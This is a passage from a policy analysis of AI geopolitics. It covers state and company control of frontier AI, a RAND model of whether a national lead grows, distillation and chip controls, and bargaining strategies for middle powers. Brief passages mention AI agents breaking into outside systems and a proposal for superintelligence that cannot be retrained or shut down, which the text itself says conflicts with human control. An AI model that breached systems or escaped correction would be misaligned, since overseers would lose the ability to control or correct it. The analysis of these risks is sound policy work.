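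AI companies also know more about their models than officials do. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government hadn't hired the experts it needed and was approving models through an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. As a former official from the other party, Khan may be biased, and CAISI's tests of Chinese models show that the government has some expertise. But Anthropic disputed the government's reasons for the June order in technical detail, while officials had given the company only verbal evidence. A government that can't test a model well has to choose between trusting the company and blocking the model without good reasons.

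The White House accord of September 29, 2026 suggests that the administration prefers to trust the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken into outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord leaves room for later laws, and on December 3 the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. Still, the administration asked for promises when it had about as good a reason to legislate as it is likely to get without a disaster.

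The extreme case is a company that outgrows every government. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson doubts that a company could build enough machines before its rivals caught up, but he describes how one might try. It would first automate its own research and pull ahead. It could then protect its monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. Meanwhile it would fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government too dependent on its services to interfere. Finally, it would use its AI to design machines that could rapidly build more machines.

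Davidson also points out that the government would have very strong security reasons to step in. The June withdrawal suggests that it would, since officials acted within days of a model's release over what may have been a minor flaw. But that company was one of several competitors, and the country could manage without its newest models. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all relied on one company's AI, an order to switch it off would hurt the government as much as the company. It is therefore best to prevent such a monopoly before anybody depends on it.

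### How other states take their share

The Chinese government has much firmer control over its AI companies, although many of them are private. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the authorities. The James Madison Institute, which opposes similar rules in the United States, describes this as a state veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content they can produce. State funds pay for much of the chip industry. The government also takes tiny stakes in companies that come with special rights. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and got to name one of its three directors.

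A government that uses this control may frighten investors and make the companies it controls less valuable. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares, two days before what would have been the largest stock market debut in history. Over the next two years Alibaba, which owned part of Ant, lost more than two thirds of its market value, partly because investors feared further intervention. Private investors haven't abandoned Chinese AI, however, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October 2026.

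Saudi Arabia is buying stakes in AI companies it can't control. In February 2026, its state-owned AI company, Humain, invested $3 billion in xAI as part of a $20 billion funding round and received a significant minority stake. Investors from the United Arab Emirates have joined OpenAI's latest round. If these companies succeed, the Gulf states will share in their profits, and the investments may help them get chips and data centres. But xAI has to obey American export controls whoever its shareholders are, so the US government could still cut Saudi Arabia off from models it helped fund.

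India's government gives domestic developers access to publicly funded chips instead of cash. Kalash cites reports that it may take a small stake in one developer, Sarvam AI, in return. India would get modest income and a company it can regulate at home, but not a frontier model, because Sarvam is much smaller than the American and Chinese leaders.

### Whether states should own AI companies

Sanders argues that the public has earned a share, because AI companies trained their models on books, code, art and conversations that millions of people produced. Kalash adds that these companies also benefit from public research grants, energy and defence contracts. Giving up a small stake might even benefit them, if it made voters less hostile and heavier regulation less likely. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan points to Intel, whose shares had quintupled by June 2026, as a sign that a government stake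 needn't harm a company. This is weak evidence, because it is one company's share price during a boom, and the government's stake later lost a third of its peak value within weeks.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. It argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so companies have to compete to find out. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and they might also influence what AI systems tell people. R Street prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Other critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and push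 them to move abroad.

These objections are strong against a stake large enough to run a company, but weaker against a 5% stake without votes, which would leave managers free to choose the company's products. The government would still, however, make money from a company it is supposed to regulate. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and a safety order cut the share price by a tenth, it would lose about $6 billion. Kalash would address this by putting the shares in a separate fund, limiting its voting rights and promising never to rescue the companies. That would help, but strict regulation would still hurt the government's overall finances, and ministers would know it. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits would have much the same problem.

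If a government wants income, a higher tax on profits is simpler than owning shares and doesn't require officials to pick companies. Shares make more sense if AI companies could become enormously valuable years before they pay much tax. A controlling stake is justified only if the public needs a say in decisions that ordinary laws can't reach, and the people exercising that say would be chosen by politicians.

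### Signs of which side is winning

Governments would be capturing the income from AI if taxes and dividends from AI companies grew as fast as the companies' profits, but companies would be keeping it if those profits soared while tax revenue fell as a share of the economy. A change in how countries tax profits would be much stronger evidence than a donated stake in OpenAI, which would make headlines but bring in relatively little money. If competition kept AI prices very low, most of the gains would go to customers rather than to governments or companies.

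One sign of who leads in capability is who uses the best models first. Companies are ahead if they keep their strongest systems internal for months and officials learn about them from the news. Governments are catching up if they can run those systems on their own computers, with staff who can test and adapt them without the company's help. If a company with no close competitor refused a military request and the government backed down, that would also suggest companies were ahead.

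Who gains control depends partly on the courts and Congress. A final court victory for Anthropic would make it harder for the government to punish companies for the limits they set, while a defeat would encourage officials to threaten other companies. A law that let the government block unsafe models, with published standards and a right of appeal, would probably give the government more lasting power than the improvised orders of 2026, because companies would find the law harder to challenge. The clearest sign that companies had more control than the government would be a developer releasing an important model despite a government request to delay it, and suffering no consequences.

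## Whether an early lead grows or fades

The first country to build very advanced AI might keep pulling further ahead, or its rivals might catch up within a few years. People who expect one dominant state usually assume that the lead would grow, while those who expect a balance of power or wide diffusion usually assume that it would fade. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), models both possibilities together. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. This definition depends on whether the lead keeps growing, not on how large it is at a given moment.

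### Four gaps between two blocs

The model compares two blocs, a leader and a follower, in four ways. Technology (x) is how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI. Deployment (z) is how much AI adds to the workforce. Hardware (h) is the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI, and capital (κ) is the other machines and buildings per person. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can.

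Each gap, written with a Δ, is a difference between natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and its AI gives it 1.5 times as much labour per person. If the blocs have equal capital, the leader's income is about 2.2 times the follower's. The leader's higher productivity then makes investment there more profitable, and once its capital has grown to match, its income is three times the follower's. Sytsma considers one case in which capital adjusts immediately and another in which it takes years.

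### How a lead feeds on itself

Better AI is worth using in more places, so a lead in technology produces a lead in deployment. Wider use produces data and experience, which improve the technology further. Higher income also pays for more hardware. But the follower copies, buys and builds, which tends to close all the gaps. The table shows how much each gap changes per year.

| Gap | Change per year |
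|---|---|
| Technology | φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh) |
| Deployment | ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0) |
| Hardware | ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh |

The first term in each row is the leader's head start, which lasts for a fixed period and then fades. The λ terms show how each gap would change by itself. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows faster as it widens, as in an intelligence explosion. The terms β, ρ and μ connect the gaps. β is how strongly use improves technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware. The τ term slows deployment when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. The leader also learns only from AI that it can run, so β multiplies the smaller of Δz and Δh.

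Once the head start is over, the equations determine whether the gaps close. With plentiful hardware, they close if

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ.

The second condition compares how quickly the follower catches up, on the left side, with the strength of the loop from deployment to technology and back, on the right. If the loop is stronger, the gaps widen even though each would shrink by itself.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income and investment instead. If capital adjusts quickly, the gaps then close if

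τ > λz, λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx(λh + μ) > βμ.

Slow capital delays the effect of a widening technology gap on a follower's income but doesn't prevent it. When hardware is also scarce, the last inequality still has to hold, along with some more complicated conditions.

### A scaling wall and a flywheel

Sytsma illustrates these conditions with several imagined futures. In the *scaling wall*, AI progress runs into limits and followers catch up easily. All three λ values are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because λx + λz is negative (−0.5) and λxλz (0.0625) is greater than βρ (0.005). Scarce hardware doesn't change this result.

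In the *development flywheel*, followers also catch up quickly if nothing else happens, since all three λ values are −0.2. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81 while λxλz is only 0.04, and the lead grows without an intelligence explosion. With plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gap would eventually double about once a year, so a twofold lead would become fourfold and then sixteenfold. With scarce hardware, the gap would still double every four and a half years, because βμ is 0.09 and λx(λh + μ) is only 0.02.

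The flywheel requires extremely fast learning. With a β of 0.9, a country that used twice as much AI as its rival would make its technology almost 1.9 times as good within a year from experience alone, before any copying. With the scaling wall's β, the same experience would improve its technology by about 3.5%. The flywheel therefore shows that a lead can grow even if AI doesn't improve itself, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

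### What the simulations found

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with random values for most of the parameters. The runs covered four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital adjustment, with 500 runs for each combination. The table shows the results after 20 years.

| Head start | Income gap reaches 100-fold, fast capital | Income gap reaches 100-fold, slow capital | Lead fades, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital |
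|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20% | 22% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 21% | 20% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 22% | 20% |

A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded, because the stability conditions don't include the head start. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

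Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove two. The flywheel rarely produces a gap that large by itself because growing deployment soon runs into hardware limits, after which reinvestment takes over. The gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold with an intelligence explosion, and usually longer without one.

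These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew each parameter evenly from a wide range, often without data on which values were more likely. The range for λx was −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore expect a 100-fold gap to be much rarer than it is in the table.

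The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after copying. This gives the speed at which the leader would pull away, but λx measures how much that speed rises as the lead grows. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

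### Early and late intervention

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research and restricts its access to chips and other supplies. *Ecosystem containment* keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

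| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped most against an intelligence explosion. In that scenario, strong denial prevented about 25% of the 100-fold gaps if it began early, twice as many as if it began at the fivefold mark. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, but the results support this less clearly for slower kinds of divergence, where a strong policy that started late still did very well. The results without an explosion also come from only about 80 runs.

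Denial does poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because of how Sytsma defined denial. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, so if λx starts at 0.3, the technology gap still reinforces itself. A policy that slowed the leader's research more might work better, but it isn't obvious how a follower could carry one out. In reality, the leader, the United States, is restricting chips, and its follower has fewer ways to restrict American AI.

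### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is probably the rest of the world. RAND's own summary, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Geopolitics of AGI), notes that the model has no third countries or alliances and measures income, not military power. The model also leaves out ordinary trade, so the follower can't buy the leader's AI services or withhold a part the leader needs.

The model assumes that AI stays under control and that markets are competitive. It leaves out random breakthroughs and how each bloc shares its income among its people. It gives any head starts in technology, deployment and hardware to the same bloc, although one country could lead in research while another used AI more widely. The model also holds the strength of each feedback constant, so a lead that starts to grow keeps growing forever. Sytsma notes that if large gaps were easier to close than small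 ones, the lead would level off, perhaps at a very high level.

### How far behind the followers are

No country yet has AI that can replace all human workers, so nobody can test the whole model. But there is a lot of evidence about the technology gap, which researchers usually measure in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Published figures usually use the first measure, because the second requires a forecast.

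Backward-looking estimates for 2026 disagree about whether China's lag behind the US is shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a shrinking lag in July. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that two months earlier the US government's testers at CAISI had found a growing lag, while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and its *Data Insights* gives a separate figure for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware has the most recent estimate.

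| Period | Comparison with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average |
| Most of 2025 | Chinese open-weight models (NDTV) | 6–10 months |
| January to May 2026 | All open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (The Decoder) | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models (NDTV) | 4–7 months |
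| October 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity only (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Chinese models (Tom's Hardware) | Up to 9 months |

These figures come from different tests, so differences between rows may not reflect real changes. The lag also changes abruptly whenever either side releases a strong model. Followers have probably stayed about four to nine months behind for most of the past two years, with some signs of a wider gap since the autumn.

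Test scores can make the same gap look much smaller. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model at 47, though it had recently changed its method. Models tend to bunch together on tests that have become easy for them, so a 3% difference in scores doesn't mean China is only days behind.

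All these comparisons use released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### How much distillation helps

Chinese developers would probably be much further behind if they couldn't learn from American models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The think tank estimates that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. That leaves a lag close to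 the one Epoch AI measures, though the match may be partly luck because the evidence on distillation is scarce.

Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones (CNAS, 2026), so the practice isn't suspicious in itself. But Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes how Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. ChinaTalk reports a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

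American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning and try to detect people who are collecting it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic believes this has cut the data that distillers obtain by 90–99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. The defences are weaker for programming, because a customer has to see the code that a model writes and the steps it takes. A rival can train on these and run the code to check that it works.

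Distillation can shorten a lag but can't put the follower in front, because a follower that had caught up would have nothing left to copy. Followers can also skip experiments that others have shown to fail, and training data that costs a leading company a great deal may be far cheaper a few months later. In Sytsma's model, all of this makes λx more negative. If the new defences work, λx will move towards zero, and less self-improvement by the leader will be enough to make the gap grow.

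### Chip controls

American export controls slow China mainly by limiting its compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back far more than a shortage of talent, data or electricity. Cheap electricity makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for the shortage of chips.

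Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks this difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, though early evidence suggests that the new limits on renting have had an effect. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity.

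The size of the effect is uncertain. In the Institute for Progress estimate, a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead, so each halving of China's compute would set it back a little over three months. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with Chinese companies, but 12 months is plausible if distillation recovers half of a 13-month lead. A 24-month lead would require something more, such as much faster American progress.

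Controls also encourage China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence argues that such adaptation could weaken the controls. For now, Chinese hardware is far enough behind that the controls probably help the American lead more than they hurt it.

### Falling prices

Capabilities that only the leader has today soon become cheap. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 now would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. The rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. Part of the fall comes from smaller models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data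 insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier.

Falling prices help followers with little compute. After about 13 months of falling prices, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could run as much of today's AI as the leader can run now. The leader would have better models by then, but for many jobs that wouldn't matter. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight model, which made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

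Falling prices therefore weaken ρ, Sytsma's symbol for the link from better technology to wider deployment. They matter less where a few months' head start is valuable in itself, as in cyberattacks or AI research. The leader also gets cheaper AI and can spend the savings on more experiments.

### Whether the lead comes from compute or algorithms

A lead that comes from better algorithms should fade faster than one from chips, because rivals can copy ideas. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less compute than many outsiders had assumed.

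ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports some of Kaplan's evidence. AI companies first train a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were also about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1 scored 142.5.

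This doesn't show that compute was unimportant, because reinforcement learning needs compute too. Qian cites an estimate that training after the text-prediction stage will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies find better algorithms by running many experiments, so a country with more chips can test more ideas. Some improvements also work better at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over the older design grew as models got larger.

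Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably couldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests they can't copy everything they need. The American lead therefore looks more durable than one based on ideas alone, but it depends on China remaining short of chips.

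### Which feedbacks are already at work

Reinvestment in hardware is the easiest feedback to see. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year, less than its annualised revenue, so customers could be paying for much of it. The effect is weaker for the country as a whole. Furman measured a rise in data-centre spending equal to 1.3% of GDP, near the bottom of the 0.3% to 10% range that Sytsma used to set μ.

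AI has also begun to speed up AI research. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, found that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought that much of the increase came from AI itself. The finding is uncertain, however. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and the increase may apply only to tasks that are easy to grade. Anthropic removed the details of what was causing the speedup, partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

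Faster research lengthens the lag between countries only if it helps the leader more than the follower, and Chinese developers say that their models speed up their work too. But as in Davidson's growth formula, a constant lag in months becomes a wider gap in capability when progress speeds up, so the same data could support either side of the debate. Copying has so far kept the lag from growing much but has not closed it.

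There is much less evidence that wide use of AI improves the technology. Developers clearly value records of real work, and ChinaTalk reports that Xiaomi collected customers' coding sessions with Claude. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of spreading open models across the economy and improving them through use. If this strategy worked well, it would help the follower instead of the leader. But Qian finds that China's industry for specialised training data is still at a very early stage, and that Chinese laboratories still buy such data from others. Sytsma had no data for estimating β or ρ, so nobody can yet tell whether learning from use is closer to the flywheel or to the scaling wall.

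## How much bargaining power other countries keep

Most countries are neither the leader nor the follower, the only two players in Sytsma's model. They will have to get the best AI from the United States or China, or do without it. What they can offer an AI power, what they can withhold from it, and how long it continues to need them will determine whether they become dependants.

Advanced or sizeable countries that can't match the two leaders in frontier AI, such as Japan, Germany, India and Britain, are usually called *middle powers*. Their access proved insecure in June 2026, when the US government cut off all foreign users less than two weeks after Anthropic extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

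### Four worlds for middle powers

The best strategy for a middle power depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the *frontier premium*, meaning how much more useful the best systems are than free or cheap substitutes.

In the scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group of companies builds systems that nobody else can easily copy, because performance depends on huge amounts of compute and the companies have learned to prevent distillation. As the systems get better at hacking and military work, American security agencies push to limit who can use them. Washington then has a reason to ration access and the power to do it. Carnegie advises other countries to hold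 a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

The table sets out all four worlds. Apart from the advice for Chokepoint World, the entries in the last three columns are inferences from the two variables.

| World | Progress | Premium | Likely winners | Likely losers | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
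| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The United States and suppliers it can't replace | Countries with nothing it needs | Control something essential and trade it for access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The leader and its trusted allies | Countries in the lower tiers | Negotiate a place in the top tier, and use the extra time to build alternatives |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that reorganise quickly | Countries with rigid firms and governments | Adopt AI everywhere and strengthen defences against misuse |
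| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries with good engineers and managers | Countries that neglect skills | Train people and help ordinary firms use AI |

The United States has already moved some way towards tiered access. The Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides* reports that allies heard at the G7 that frontier models would be for "trusted partners". It warns that Washington could ration India's access while Beijing courts India, leaving it not fully independent of either.

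The two variables are connected, because progress that comes mainly from more compute may be fast and may also leave everyone without much compute far behind. The premium also depends on the task. A model six months old may be good enough to summarise contracts but not to defend a power grid against hackers who have the newest one.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts Europe's possible futures differently, by whether AI becomes a commodity and how much capital its suppliers need. In one of the four futures, models are interchangeable, like crude oil, but only enormous companies can afford to produce them. A small frontier premium therefore wouldn't guarantee a country many suppliers, although it would make switching between them easier.

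Winter-Levy and colleagues think supply-chain chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that threaten middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst outcomes. But they warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan has benefited from investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, when nobody could have known how important chips would become.

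### What the Netherlands could do with its lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each costs roughly $200 million or more, and ASML has recently delivered only about fifty a year. TSMC needs these machines to make the chips that American AI companies use.

If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, AI companies would keep all the chips they have, and TSMC could go on making chips with its existing machines. The United States would mainly lose growth in its chip supply. Suppose factories make 10 million AI chips this year and plan to make 50% more each year. Without new machines, they would make 10 million next year instead of 15 million, and 30 million over the next three years instead of about 71 million. The embargo would eventually be very damaging, but it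 would do the least harm in its first year, which might be the year that mattered in an intelligence explosion. ASML could do damage sooner by withholding spare parts and maintenance.

This is probably enough leverage to keep access to American models on normal commercial terms, because the United States gives up little by granting access and American AI companies want foreign customers anyway. Other countries probably couldn't use it to get a veto over how the American armed forces use AI, because the US government would accept large economic losses to avoid that.

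Replacing ASML would be slow. Researchers began serious work on the technology in the 1990s, and chipmakers started mass production with it only around 2019. The machines also depend on specialised suppliers, such as Germany's Zeiss, which makes their extremely smooth mirrors. Chinese engineers had a prototype by 2025 but hadn't yet made working chips with it. AI could speed up the design of a substitute, but somebody would still have to build the factories that make the parts. ASML's position looks safe for years at today's pace of research, but nobody can say how long it would last once AI did most of the engineering.

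Withholding ASML's machines would also invite retaliation. A subsidiary in San Diego makes their light source, so Washington could stop production by blocking that one component. It could also impose tariffs, withhold AI chips or question its commitment to defend the Netherlands. Most of the machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch embargo would hurt other middle powers before it hurt the United States. Taiwan could act faster by withholding chips, but it is among the countries least able to threaten Washington because it depends on American support against China.

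A chokepoint is therefore better for deterring a cut-off than for winning new concessions. The leverage would be stronger if the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, since the United States would find it much harder to replace or punish them all at once.

### Davidson's two-stage plan

Tom Davidson, who thinks one country could outgrow the rest of the world, proposed a plan for middle powers in a 2026 essay for Forethought. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, but thinks China might get there first or win the industrial expansion that follows. He argues that the United States therefore needs its allies, and that they should demand something in return.

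In the first stage, during the intelligence explosion, middle powers try to keep as much economic and military leverage as possible. Above all, they should insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson thinks this alone might keep them prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with factories, physical labour, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies kept 20% of the gains and three quarters of the rest went to foreign owners of these other inputs, those owners would get 60% of the total. Their share would fall if one AI company had no competitors, or if AI and robots let the United States rebuild the world's factories at home.

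Davidson wants middle powers to host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, use American AI widely, support American foreign policy and buy large stakes in AI companies, so that the United States would lose more by cutting them off. Buying stakes looks like weak protection. Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026), but a stake, like Saudi Arabia's in xAI, doesn't protect a country from American export controls.

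Davidson also suggests that allies could eventually demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke a deal to exchange chips for access. The switches would give allies leverage even after the United States stopped needing them, which might happen soon after it got superintelligence. But they would also give foreign governments power over the country's most important infrastructure, so Washington seems unlikely to agree unless it is desperate for chips.

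The second stage is a fallback in case the United States seems about to dominate the world anyway. Middle powers would first ask for a pause or slowdown. They would also demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still outgrow them economically, but their citizens could be rich and free.

On an optimistic view, the United States would give up little by making this promise, since ruling other countries isn't an important goal for it. But Davidson sees a serious difficulty, which is that the promise would be fully binding only if no future American government could retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or destroy its data centres. The United States would therefore have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently. Foreign inspectors would also have to judge whether people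 could still overpower the system, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

The second stage also conflicts with keeping AI under human control. If the system had bad goals, the protections against Washington corrupting it would also prevent anyone from correcting it. A weaker version, such as a rule that several allied governments must approve changes to the most powerful military AI, would avoid some of this danger. The United States could break such a rule, but not secretly. Davidson wants middle powers to start with modest demands now, such as seeing the specifications for AI that the US government uses, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

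He admits that stronger middle powers could make war, reckless racing and the spread of bioweapons more likely. But a world with many robust democracies wouldn't depend on the American political system surviving.

### Turning to China

Davidson argues that middle powers can't bargain with the United States unless they can get frontier AI elsewhere, and that China is the only other source. If the United States denied them the access they need for their security, he thinks they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He acknowledges that this is far outside mainstream politics today.

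China is a usable but inferior alternative. Its models still trail the American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and it has far less computing power, so it would struggle to meet Europe's or Japan's demand in addition to its own. However, middle powers make what China lacks. With ASML's machines and TSMC's chips, China could become a much better supplier, so the threat to switch to China is stronger than its present position suggests. For the same reason, Washington would probably treat any serious preparation for a switch as a hostile act.

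The threat is least credible from the countries with the most to sell. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection, partly against China itself. A Dutch or German threat is somewhat more plausible, but either country would exchange dependence on one government for dependence on another.

Using Chinese open-weight models is a less drastic way to have an alternative. A country can run a downloaded model on its own computers, and Beijing can't take it back. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends that middle powers together threaten to switch to open-weight models if the United States restricts access. Some countries already use both suppliers. For example, Business Standard reports that Saudi Arabia's Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model while also buying Nvidia chips. This option gives a country real leverage when the frontier premium is small, but much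 less in Chokepoint World. Chinese companies might also stop releasing their best models.

### Selling what stays scarce, or building a joint model

Anton Leicht has proposed two very different strategies. In the first, he advises middle powers not to compete on models, but to buy enough compute to run essential services and specialise in whatever stays scarce when intelligence becomes cheap, such as chipmaking equipment, industrial data, robots and factories. They can then trade these for access to AI and protection.

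The argument depends on AI making existing industry more productive instead of replacing it. Suppose American factories produce 15 units and Chinese factories 30. The United States would need AI that made its factories twice as productive as China's to match China's output. With allies that produced another 15 units, it could do so without any advantage in AI. A United States that was only slightly ahead in AI would therefore have good reason to keep its allies supplied.

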